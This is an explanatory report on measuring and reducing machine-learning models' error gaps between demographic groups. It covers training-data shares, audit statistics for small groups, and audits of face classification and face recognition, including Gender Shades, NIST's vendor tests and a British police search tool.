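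Overall error rose steeply mainly when a group was nearly absent. This happened with the photographs when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and with skin lesions when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Across the middle of the range, overall error was nearly flat, but the errors of the separate groups still changed considerably, so a team could often lower one group's error with little increase in overall error. Weighting, tested in the same experiments, also helped most near the extremes.

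These sweeps held the total constant, so a group's number and share rose and fell together, and the results can't separate imprecision from compromise. Rolf and colleagues therefore added runs that also varied the total, and fitted the formula to all the runs. For the photographs, τ was practically zero and p was about 0.5, so a group's error depended almost entirely on its own count. For the book reviews, the total amount of data mattered more. In the skin data, older patients benefited only from images of other older patients, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. For women in the census data, p was 0.018, so doubling the number of women would shrink the first term by about 1%.

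These constants are uncertain, so the formula is more useful for explaining why small groups have higher error than for calculating how many people to recruit. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values can fit the same results, and they advise against basing prescriptions on them. For fantasy reviews, the fitted δ was practically zero with a standard deviation of 0.72, on a scale of one to five stars. Even with unlimited data, the error might therefore be zero or most of a star. The exponents also differed between groups, contrary to the assumption behind the 25% result. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* tried similar curves on other datasets, found them unstable as well, and used straight lines instead.

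### Bias, variance and noise

A gap can also exist because one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available facts. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this cause from the other two. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. A group's error then has three parts:

- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded features. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes.
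- Bias is the extra error of the typical model, meaning the majority vote of all those models. This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the extra error that arises because individual models scatter around the typical one.

The performance gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Differences in opposite directions can cancel, so two groups may have equal errors for unrelated reasons. Variance can even lower a group's error when the typical model is wrong about its members, because some individual models will be right.

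More examples reduce variance, the error that comes from imprecise learning. A more flexible model reduces bias, the kind of error caused by the compromise in the cutoff example. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about people. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without either new information or worse predictions than the existing features allow.

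Chen and colleagues applied this to the census data, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. With the full data, the model missed about 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. They projected that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 points. The false positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, a gap of 7.8 points, which they projected would be 8 points with unlimited data. So more records of the same kind would narrow the gap in false negative rates but not the gap in false positive rates.

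Women made up only about a third of the records, yet the model's overall error rate was lower for them than for men. Noise may explain much of that difference. One estimate of the unavoidable error was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. The share of high earners the model missed also varied by occupation. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories might help, because the recorded features seem to explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay.

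Their hospital data also doesn't show the expected link between group size and accuracy. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, 70.8% White and 3.4% Hispanic, and Hispanic patients had the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different errors, so death rates don't explain the pattern either.

An auditor can estimate variance by resampling the training data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate when there are many features. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when the auditor compares the gaps of two models on the same people.

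### When one group's data helps another

The more alike the groups are, the better A's examples can make up for a shortage of B's. Suppose an estimate of B's cutoff from n of B's own examples is typically off by 5/√n points, and A has so many examples that the model's estimate of A's cutoff is exact. If the true cutoffs are 2 points apart, B's own estimate is typically closer to B's true cutoff than A's cutoff is once B has seven examples. If they are 0.1 points apart, B needs more than 2,500.

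Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, solved a fuller version of this problem. In their model, the groups are two overlapping clouds of points, each with its own linear rule for the outcome, and one linear classifier learns from both. They calculated its accuracy with a method from statistical physics that lacks a full proof in this setting, and simulations matched the results. When 10% of the data came from the smaller group and the rules were similar enough, the shared classifier was more accurate for that group than one trained only on the group's own data, unless the whole dataset was very small. The larger group also benefited at intermediate dataset sizes, but not once it had plenty of its own data. When the rules were dissimilar, the shared classifier fit a compromise between them, which reduced accuracy for the smaller group.

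In this model, groups with equal numbers of examples could still have unequal accuracy. A group whose members resemble one another needs fewer examples, and in some settings the group with 10% of the data had the higher accuracy. Even when one rule was right for everybody, the classifier could favour the majority if group membership correlated with the outcome, especially when data was scarce.

Some evidence from real data supports pooling. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training a separate model for each group raised the errors for both. But extra data can also worsen performance, a possibility the scaling formula leaves out. In the skin image data that Rolf and colleagues used, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from one study, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Leaving those images out raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

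The value of giving a model group membership as an input also depends on how similar the groups are. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated a population in which features and outcome were related in the same way for both groups, then raised the disadvantaged group's share of the training set from 5% to 50%. The accuracy gap shrank as the share rose in models that had group membership as an input, but stayed about the same in models without it. This is probably because a model with this input has to learn something extra from the disadvantaged group's few examples. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar effect on real data, where groups with very small shares of the training set could lose more accuracy if the features included group membership. So group membership, which solved the cutoff problem, can hurt a tiny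 group that didn't need its own rule. When Mhasawade and colleagues made the relationship between features and outcome differ between groups, the accuracy gap widened in every model.

Training one model on both groups can also widen a gap that would exist anyway. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap between two groups under a shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. The shared model has amplified the difference if its gap is larger. The theory covers linear models and a simplified kind of neural network, and it predicts amplification in some settings even when the groups are the same size. Larger models did not remove all the gaps. Stopping training earlier, or penalising large weights by the right amount, sometimes prevented the amplification.

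### Recent theory on when shares matter

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt that raising a small group's share of the training data will help it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* tested three common predictors of which groups would gain: whether the group was rare in the original training data, whether the model did badly on it, and whether its outcomes were imbalanced. None worked consistently. For example, chest X-ray patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, but the model did no better on them when they made up more of the later training data.

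The paper's own explanation is based on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts each input before giving an answer. A's examples can stand in for B's if people from the two groups with the same outcome get similar numbers; otherwise the model needs examples from B. A theorem makes part of this precise using ε, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the network's last layer is retrained on each of two datasets that differ only in their mix of groups, neither group's accuracy can differ between the two resulting models by more than 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy.

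A test with handwritten digits, coloured red or green, illustrates this. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when that group's share of the data fell, but changing the shares of red and green digits made almost no difference. The distance ε was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between the colours. The theorem is loose, since it would permit a change of about 17 points even for colour. The real datasets provide stronger evidence, because groups with more distinct representations also tended to be more sensitive to their share.

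For two large radiology models, the distances correctly predicted that balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure would matter more than balancing it by gender or race. Balancing by view or procedure raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The demographic categories were coarse, such as White and non-White, and finer ones might behave differently. The paper warns that people could misuse such findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups.

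Equal numbers may not be the best target even where groups' shares of the data matter. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied datasets with four subgroups, formed by combining two outcomes with a yes-or-no attribute. In their theoretical model, a training set with 25% from each subgroup reached an average subgroup accuracy of 0.921. They calculated this average for 117,649 other mixes, spread over the whole range, and the best tenth all scored at least 0.918. They also trained real models on 343 mixes for each of four image and text datasets. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one, and some beat it.

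Pan and colleagues also calculated which change to a given mix of examples would raise accuracy fastest. The calculated direction was often, but not always, towards equal numbers, and the two directions differed most when nearly all the examples had the same outcome. In cases chosen because the directions differed, following the calculation improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal numbers. The calculation needs an estimate of how easily the model can distinguish each attribute. Noisy data makes that estimate unreliable, and the calculation becomes much harder as the number of subgroups grows.

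Equal numbers of examples may also leave groups with unequal error because the same imprecision in a model can affect one group more than another, as *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out. Suppose a shared model predicts blood pressure from weight and its slope is slightly wrong. The resulting error grows with a person's distance from the average weight. If B's weights are spread three times as widely as A's around the same average, B's mean squared error from the wrong slope is nine times A's, even if each group supplied half of the data.

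## Measuring a model's errors group by group

To find out how well a model works for a group, an auditor has to test it on members of the group who weren't in its training data, because counting the group's training examples isn't enough. This is difficult because groups with few training examples usually have few test examples too.

### What an overall score can hide

Suppose a model is correct for 99% of group A, which makes up 95% of the people it serves, and for 70% of group B, the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 97.6%, even though its error rate for B is 30 times its error rate for A. Raising B's accuracy to 99% would add only about 1.5 points to the overall score, and a fall in A's accuracy from 99% to 97.5% would nearly cancel that gain. A team that chooses models by overall accuracy therefore has little reason to improve accuracy for B.

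An average can also hide a model's errors on a rare outcome. DeVore, Yang and Stewart (2020), in *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes*, used the records of 7,184 students, 12% of whom got a D or an F. Their first classifier identified only 20% of the D and F students. A tuned model for grades of C or below identified 69% of those students overall, but 61% of the women among them and 78% of those whose parents had no degree. Because men made up 82% of the sample, the overall figure mostly reflected the model's performance on men.

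### Building a test set that includes small groups

A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set underrepresents the same groups. If group B is 5% of the collection but 20% of the people the model will serve, the model above scores 97.6% on the test set and 93.2% in use.

Even when a collection matches the population, a random test set of 1,000 people will have only about 50 from B, which makes B's error rates hard to measure precisely. The auditor can fix this by oversampling, which means choosing how many people to test from each group. Weighting each group's result by its share of the population still gives an overall figure. If the auditor also adds extra people who have the disease, the true and false positive rates remain valid because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but the auditor has to recalculate precision using the real base rate.

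In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) built a test set from a public archive of chest X-rays. From 41,168 images, one per patient, they drew 35 positive examples of each of 11 labels for each of five racial groups, or every example where there were fewer than 35, for a total of 1,757 images. Those smaller combinations had no positive examples left for training. When a group has so few images, using more of them to measure the model's error leaves fewer for training the model to reduce it, so improving both requires new data.

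### How far a small sample can mislead

When a model is right about a share p of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A measured accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the test includes 50 people from a group, 1.9 with 500 and 0.6 with 5,000. The margin depends on the number of people tested from the group, not on the group's share of the test set.

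With 50 people, the formula puts the true accuracy between 89% and 101%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their software, avoids this problem and gives 85% to 98%. Another common method is the bootstrap, which recalculates a figure on thousands of random resamples of the test set and reports the range that covers most of the results.

A true positive rate is calculated only from the people who have the outcome. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 1%, that is ten people. If the model correctly identifies eight of them, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. The false positive rate from the same test is far more precise because it is calculated from the other 990 people.

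A perfect score on a small group is also weak evidence. A model with a true error rate of 10% would still get 30 people in a row right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so no errors among 30 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors on n people, the upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/n.

The margin of error on the gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With 5,000 people from A and 50 from B, both measured at 95%, the margin is 6.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from B, so testing more people from A would barely reduce it.

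Many audits compare each gap with a fixed tolerance, such as 10 points. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. On two standard datasets, a 10-point tolerance flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be chance, and it passed a large group whose smaller gap was statistically significant. They also calculated how large a group must be for a disparity to be detectable, given the share of people the model turns down. If the model turns down half of all people, at least nine members of a group of 10 must be refused before a disadvantage can be detected. If it turns down 90%, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 people.

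When there is this little evidence, whether a model passes can depend on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimist, who passes a model unless the data show that it falls below a standard, and a pessimist, who passes it only if the data show that it meets the standard. Suppose the standard is 90% accuracy for every group. The optimist passes a model that scores 86% on 50 people, because its true accuracy could be as high as 94%, but fails one with the same score on 1,000 people, because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate. The pessimist fails even a model that scores 95% on 50 people, because its true accuracy could be just under 90%.

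*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model when the confidence intervals for its performance gaps include zero. A developer can pass this kind of test by testing very few people from a group, because small samples give wide intervals. For a medical tool, it seems safer to require evidence that the gaps are small, though that will also fail good models whose developers can't find enough people to test.

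### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Audits that compare many groups often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that such measures are too high on average, even when a model serves all groups equally.

Suppose 5,000 people fall into 100 groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every group. The measured accuracies will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the highest and lowest will typically be about 28 points apart. If the same people fall into five groups of 1,000, the gap will be about 3 points. So a model can look much less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in anything from 5 to 150 groups and found that all six summary measures they tried, including ones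 built into Microsoft's and IBM's fairness software, were too high.

They recommend using the variance of accuracy across groups, because its error has an exact formula:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

An auditor can estimate the last term from the group sizes and subtract it. In the example with 100 groups, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured variance also averages 0.0032, so the corrected figure is about zero, as it should be.

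A bootstrap interval around the result needs a further correction, because resampling adds a second round of noise about as large as the first. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 groups that were all served equally well. The usual 95% bootstrap interval never included the true variance of zero, and correcting only once didn't help. With both corrections, the interval included zero more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, it included the true variance in 93% to 95% of runs.

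The choice of method changed the conclusion for another model that predicts high earners from the census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and the oldest age band had only about 15 people in the test set, too few to tell. The corrected variance also doesn't identify which group the model performs poorly on.

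### Pooled estimates

For an estimate of one small group's accuracy, statisticians often combine its own result with the result for everyone, trusting the group's own figure more as the group gets larger. In the simplest version,

estimate = w × group's accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy

where w is the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose overall accuracy is 92%, true accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, and B scores 80%. With 20 people from B, w is 0.17 and the pooled estimate is 90%. With 2,000 people, w is 0.95 and the estimate is 80.6%.

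*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate version that pulls each group's figure towards a prediction from a regression fitted to all the groups.

Pooling makes estimates steadier, but it can hide the failure the audit is meant to find. If the model's true accuracy for B is 80%, an estimate of 90% from 20 people is badly wrong. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy pooling in simulated school-test results increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups they were pooled with. How much to pool is still unsettled, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes using formal validation to choose between pooled estimates. An auditor who pools should print the raw figure beside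 the pooled one.

### Many groups, combinations and searches

If a model serves 20 groups equally well, an auditor who tests each group at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect. For a group of 50 people with 95% accuracy, correcting for 100 tests widens the margin of error from 6 percentage points to nearly 11.

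A looser rule limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses this rule to flag groups that may need help and a stricter one to certify that a model works well, since a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. Cherian and Candès tested the flagging rule on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among 6,781 people, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, whereas earlier analyses had concentrated on race.

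Combinations of attributes matter because a model can do well for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall and still fail darker-skinned women, as the Gender Shades audit in the next section found. But combining attributes quickly splits any test set into very small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A test set of 10,000 people would average about four people per group.

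One earlier proposal multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from tiny groups count for little. Himmelreich and colleagues reject this because it lowers the standard for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could give only wrong answers for a group that is less than 1% of the population and still pass. Sutariya and Petersen instead let the auditor set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. That avoids meaningless results, but it leaves the smallest groups untested.

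Some auditors use software to search for the group the model serves worst instead of naming groups in advance. This can find failures that nobody thought of, but the model's measured accuracy on the group it finds will be too low. In the example of 100 groups with a true accuracy of 80%, the worst measured score would typically be about 66%, but the same group would score about 80% on new data. Cherian and Candès therefore advise splitting the test data, searching for groups in one part and testing them in the other. Halving the data is a serious drawback for small groups, which already have few examples.

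### Sony's FHIBE benchmark

Developers of image models have had few test sets that include many kinds of people, and most of those contain photographs collected from the web without consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from Sony's AI research group, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. These shares are far from proportional to the world's population, but they give auditors many images of people whom other collections mostly leave out.

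Three data vendors recruited adults online. Participants had to pass a short English test and sign a consent form, and they sent in up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from the photographs.

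The vendors' images cost nearly $308,500, and checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. Sony's team kept just over a third of the 28,703 images it received. It removed 3,848 images because the sender might not have been the person in the picture. The team suspects that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups attracted some of the fraud.

Xiang and colleagues used the FHIBE dataset to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces, locating joints and checking whether two photographs show the same person. The models more often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were over 50, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied by model. One face detector did worst on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry, and another on men with darker skin and European ancestry. "Men" here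 means people who use he/him, because FHIBE records pronouns, not gender.

The detailed labels helped explain some gaps. One face detector did worse on men partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey and white beards. Models that find people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE but better on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older benchmark. For one of these models, the skin-tone difference in FHIBE was no longer significant among images that showed most of the body. Two test sets can therefore give different results about which group a model serves worse if their pictures differ in other ways.

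FHIBE also tests models that connect images with text. In a gender classification task, CLIP gave a neutral label to 69% of people who use he/him and 38% of those who use she/her. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry when asked what crime the person in the image had committed.

Even FHIBE has few images of many groups. Age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divide it into 1,234 combinations, with a median of nine images each. Sony's team compared the best-served and worst-served groups only where each had at least ten people, which excludes at least half of those combinations. They applied the Bonferroni correction, then reported the largest significant gap for each attribute or combination. They found larger gaps for combinations than for single attributes, but Lum and colleagues showed that dividing the same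 people into smaller groups would widen the largest measured gap anyway. The correction removes many gaps that are due to chance, but it doesn't shrink the ones that remain, and a measured gap between small groups must be large to pass it. The pictures are also easier than many from the web because people are near the camera and in the middle of the frame, so a good score on FHIBE may not carry over to harder images.

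### What an audit should report

Here is a minimal report for an invented disease test, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Group | People | With the disease | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 400 | 360/400 = 90% (87–93%) | 360/3,600 = 10% (9–11%) |
| B | 400 | 40 | 30/40 = 75% (60–86%) | 54/360 = 15% (12–19%) |
| C | 12 | 1 | Too few to estimate | Too few to estimate |
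| Not recorded | 300 | 30 | 24/30 = 80% (63–90%) | 27/270 = 10% (7–14%) |

A report on a model's errors should give the counts first so that readers can check everything else. It should count people as well as images or visits. It should also give both rates and the intervals, because which rate matters most depends on the definition of fairness, which a later section discusses. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of early warning systems that vendors control, gives an interval for every group and measure, 216 in all, including those for a group of 42 people of unknown gender. Its intervals reflect chance variation in the test sample, but not how much the results would change after retraining.

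The report should also state the score above which the model flags someone, and whether that cutoff is the same for every group. In their chest X-ray test, Sutariya and Petersen found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but at a single shared cutoff the model wrongly cleared sick patients at significantly different rates across those groups. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden this difference, because AUC averages over all possible cutoffs.

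The report should list every group and measure the auditor tested and state which ones the auditor chose in advance. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can otherwise hide a real problem by publishing only the favourable results. The report should also list groups that were too small to test. Without the row for C, a reader could assume that the model works for C, although the auditor had only one case from that group.

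## What audits of face analysis and face recognition found

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each sold software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. Their documentation included no accuracy figures on the standard tests, and none of the companies disclosed its training data. But each offered a public demonstration, so outsiders could submit photographs and count the mistakes.

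### Gender Shades

The existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing performance across groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set, had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience, another test set. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, about 22 of its 500 people.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold a large share of the seats and the African and Nordic populations have skin tones near opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist assigned each face a Fitzpatrick skin type, and the researchers classed types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labeled each person's gender based on name, title and appearance.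 Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the dataset.

These are the shares of each group that the three products got wrong:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM had the widest gap, 34.4 percentage points. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points because the set included about 270 of them, so chance cannot account for the gap. Looking at gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

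(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, which would be a different quantity. The published figures only make sense as the share of each group's faces that the software mislabelled. When Microsoft's classifier called some South African women men, for example, the error appears in the women's column. A loss of precision would have appeared in the men's.)

The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than most of the European ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.5% of any other group. The zero error rates for lighter-skinned women are based on only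 about 27 people, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. The rates for darker-skinned women are much more reliable because they are based on about 154 people.

### What the companies changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same parliamentary faces. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's error rate for this group had started at 20.8%, so the largest fall must have been for Face++ or IBM, leaving that company with an error rate of about 4%. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

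The re-audit also covered two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's classifier was wrong about 8.7% of all the faces and 31.4% of the darker-skinned women. Kairos, a smaller company, had error rates of 6.6% and 22.5%. In 2019, these two products were about as inaccurate for darker-skinned women as the products in the first audit had been in 2017. This suggests that publicity drove the improvement in the originally audited products more than general progress in the technology did, although the comparison group is only two companies, and neither was measured in the first audit. The portraits are also public, so a company that knew about the audit could have tuned its product to them.

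### Matching faces is a different task

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, not face recognition, though much of the later argument about police use of face recognition relied on it. A gender classifier assigns one of two preset labels to a single photograph. Recognition software compares photographs with each other and uses no preset labels. It finds the face in each photograph, converts it into a list of numbers with a neural network, and calculates a similarity score from the two lists. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the software reports a match. The people in the photographs are usually absent from the training data.

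The software can therefore make two kinds of mistake. In a missed match, or false negative, two photographs of one person score below the threshold. In a false match, or false positive, photographs of two people score above it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

The harm from an error depends on how face recognition is used. When someone unlocks a phone, a missed match makes them try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. When police search a database for an unknown suspect, a missed match loses them a lead, and a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion. The police search is called "one-to-many" because it compares one picture with every picture in the database, whereas unlocking a phone is "one-to-one".

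### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first large study of these errors by group, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots recorded race, so for the other collections NIST used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

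False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. Missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Comparing the two factors directly can mislead, because false matches are much rarer per comparison. Suppose one group has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and another has 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100, while their missed match rates are 1% and 3%. Someone unlocking a phone would notice the 2-point difference in missed matches more. A search of a large database involves hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the difference in false matches may matter more there.

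On the immigration photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. Children and the elderly had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Grother and colleagues suggest that a developer's location is a proxy for the mix of faces in its training data, an idea researchers had raised in 2011. Buolamwini and Gebru had included Face++ in their audit to see whether the same thing happened in gender classification, but their photos of members of six parliaments included few East Asian faces, so they had little data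 to test this.

Some one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. More accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps because they made fewer errors of any kind. Grother and colleagues did not average results across algorithms, because an agency normally buys only one and needs to know how that one performs.

Algorithms have changed a great deal since then, so the 2019 factors are not a reliable description of products on sale now. NIST still publishes regular results. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September 2026 that differences between groups persisted in the one-to-one tests even as new algorithms took the lead.

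### The British police search tool

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, found that a police search tool had a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women. News coverage of British policing often repeats this figure, which is accurate but applies only to one threshold on one set of photographs.

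The tool searches about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a source such as a security camera. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The tool uses version 5.5 of matching software from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory tested it with 401 volunteers, most of whom came from agencies for actors and extras. The rest were police cadets. Using about ten photographs of each volunteer, the laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 real custody images, with about 30,000 from each of six groups.

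In half of the test the volunteer's own custody-style portrait was in the database. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In the other half the volunteer was absent, so that any match was false. The table shows how often the software returned a false match, and how often it found a volunteer who was there, at different thresholds:

| | False match, 0.7 | False match, 0.8 | False match, 0.9 | Found, 0.8 | Found, 0.9 |
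|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rates at which the software finds people are within one percentage point of each other across the six groups, but its false match rate ranges from zero to 9.9% and is highest for Black women. An auditor who checked only how often the software finds people would miss that gap. At 0.9 there are no false matches, but the software fails to find the person in 17% of searches for Black men, compared with 1% for Asian men. Changing only the threshold therefore changes the group with the worst result from Black women to Black men.

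The 9.9% figure comes from a sample of 60 Black women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a range of about 5% to 15%. The laboratory also made about a dozen comparisons without correcting for their number. The difference in false matches between Black women and Black men would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. The difference between White and Black people in how often the software finds them at a threshold of 0.9 would not be significant after the correction.

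### Who ends up on the list

A false match harms the person whose photograph is returned from the database, not the unknown person in the security footage, so the laboratory also counted whose faces the software wrongly returned. When it searched for equal numbers of people from each group with no threshold, the top result was a Black woman 20% of the time and a White man 13% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 protected everyone to some extent, because far fewer searches returned anyone, but it protected White men the most. Among the searches that still returned someone, the top result was a Black woman 37% of the time and a White man 4% of the time.

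The mix of people police search for also affects each group's share of the false top results. When the laboratory reweighted its results to match arrests in England and Wales, Black women's share fell from 37% to 9%. Black women were only about 1% of those arrested in the counts it used, so they were still overrepresented about ninefold. White men were about 69% of arrests and 29% of the false results.

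The real database could produce a different pattern. It holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, which gives every search more chances of a false match. It also surely doesn't contain equal numbers from each group. If White men make up most of the database, as they do of arrests, a search for a White man will compare his photograph with far more similar faces than in the test, and his group's false match rate could rise more than the others'. The laboratory's balanced database was the right choice for isolating the software's behaviour, but the rates it produced don't transfer directly to police work.

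### How the police and government responded

Police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The police lead for the database later said they reversed it to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm", DESIblitz reported.

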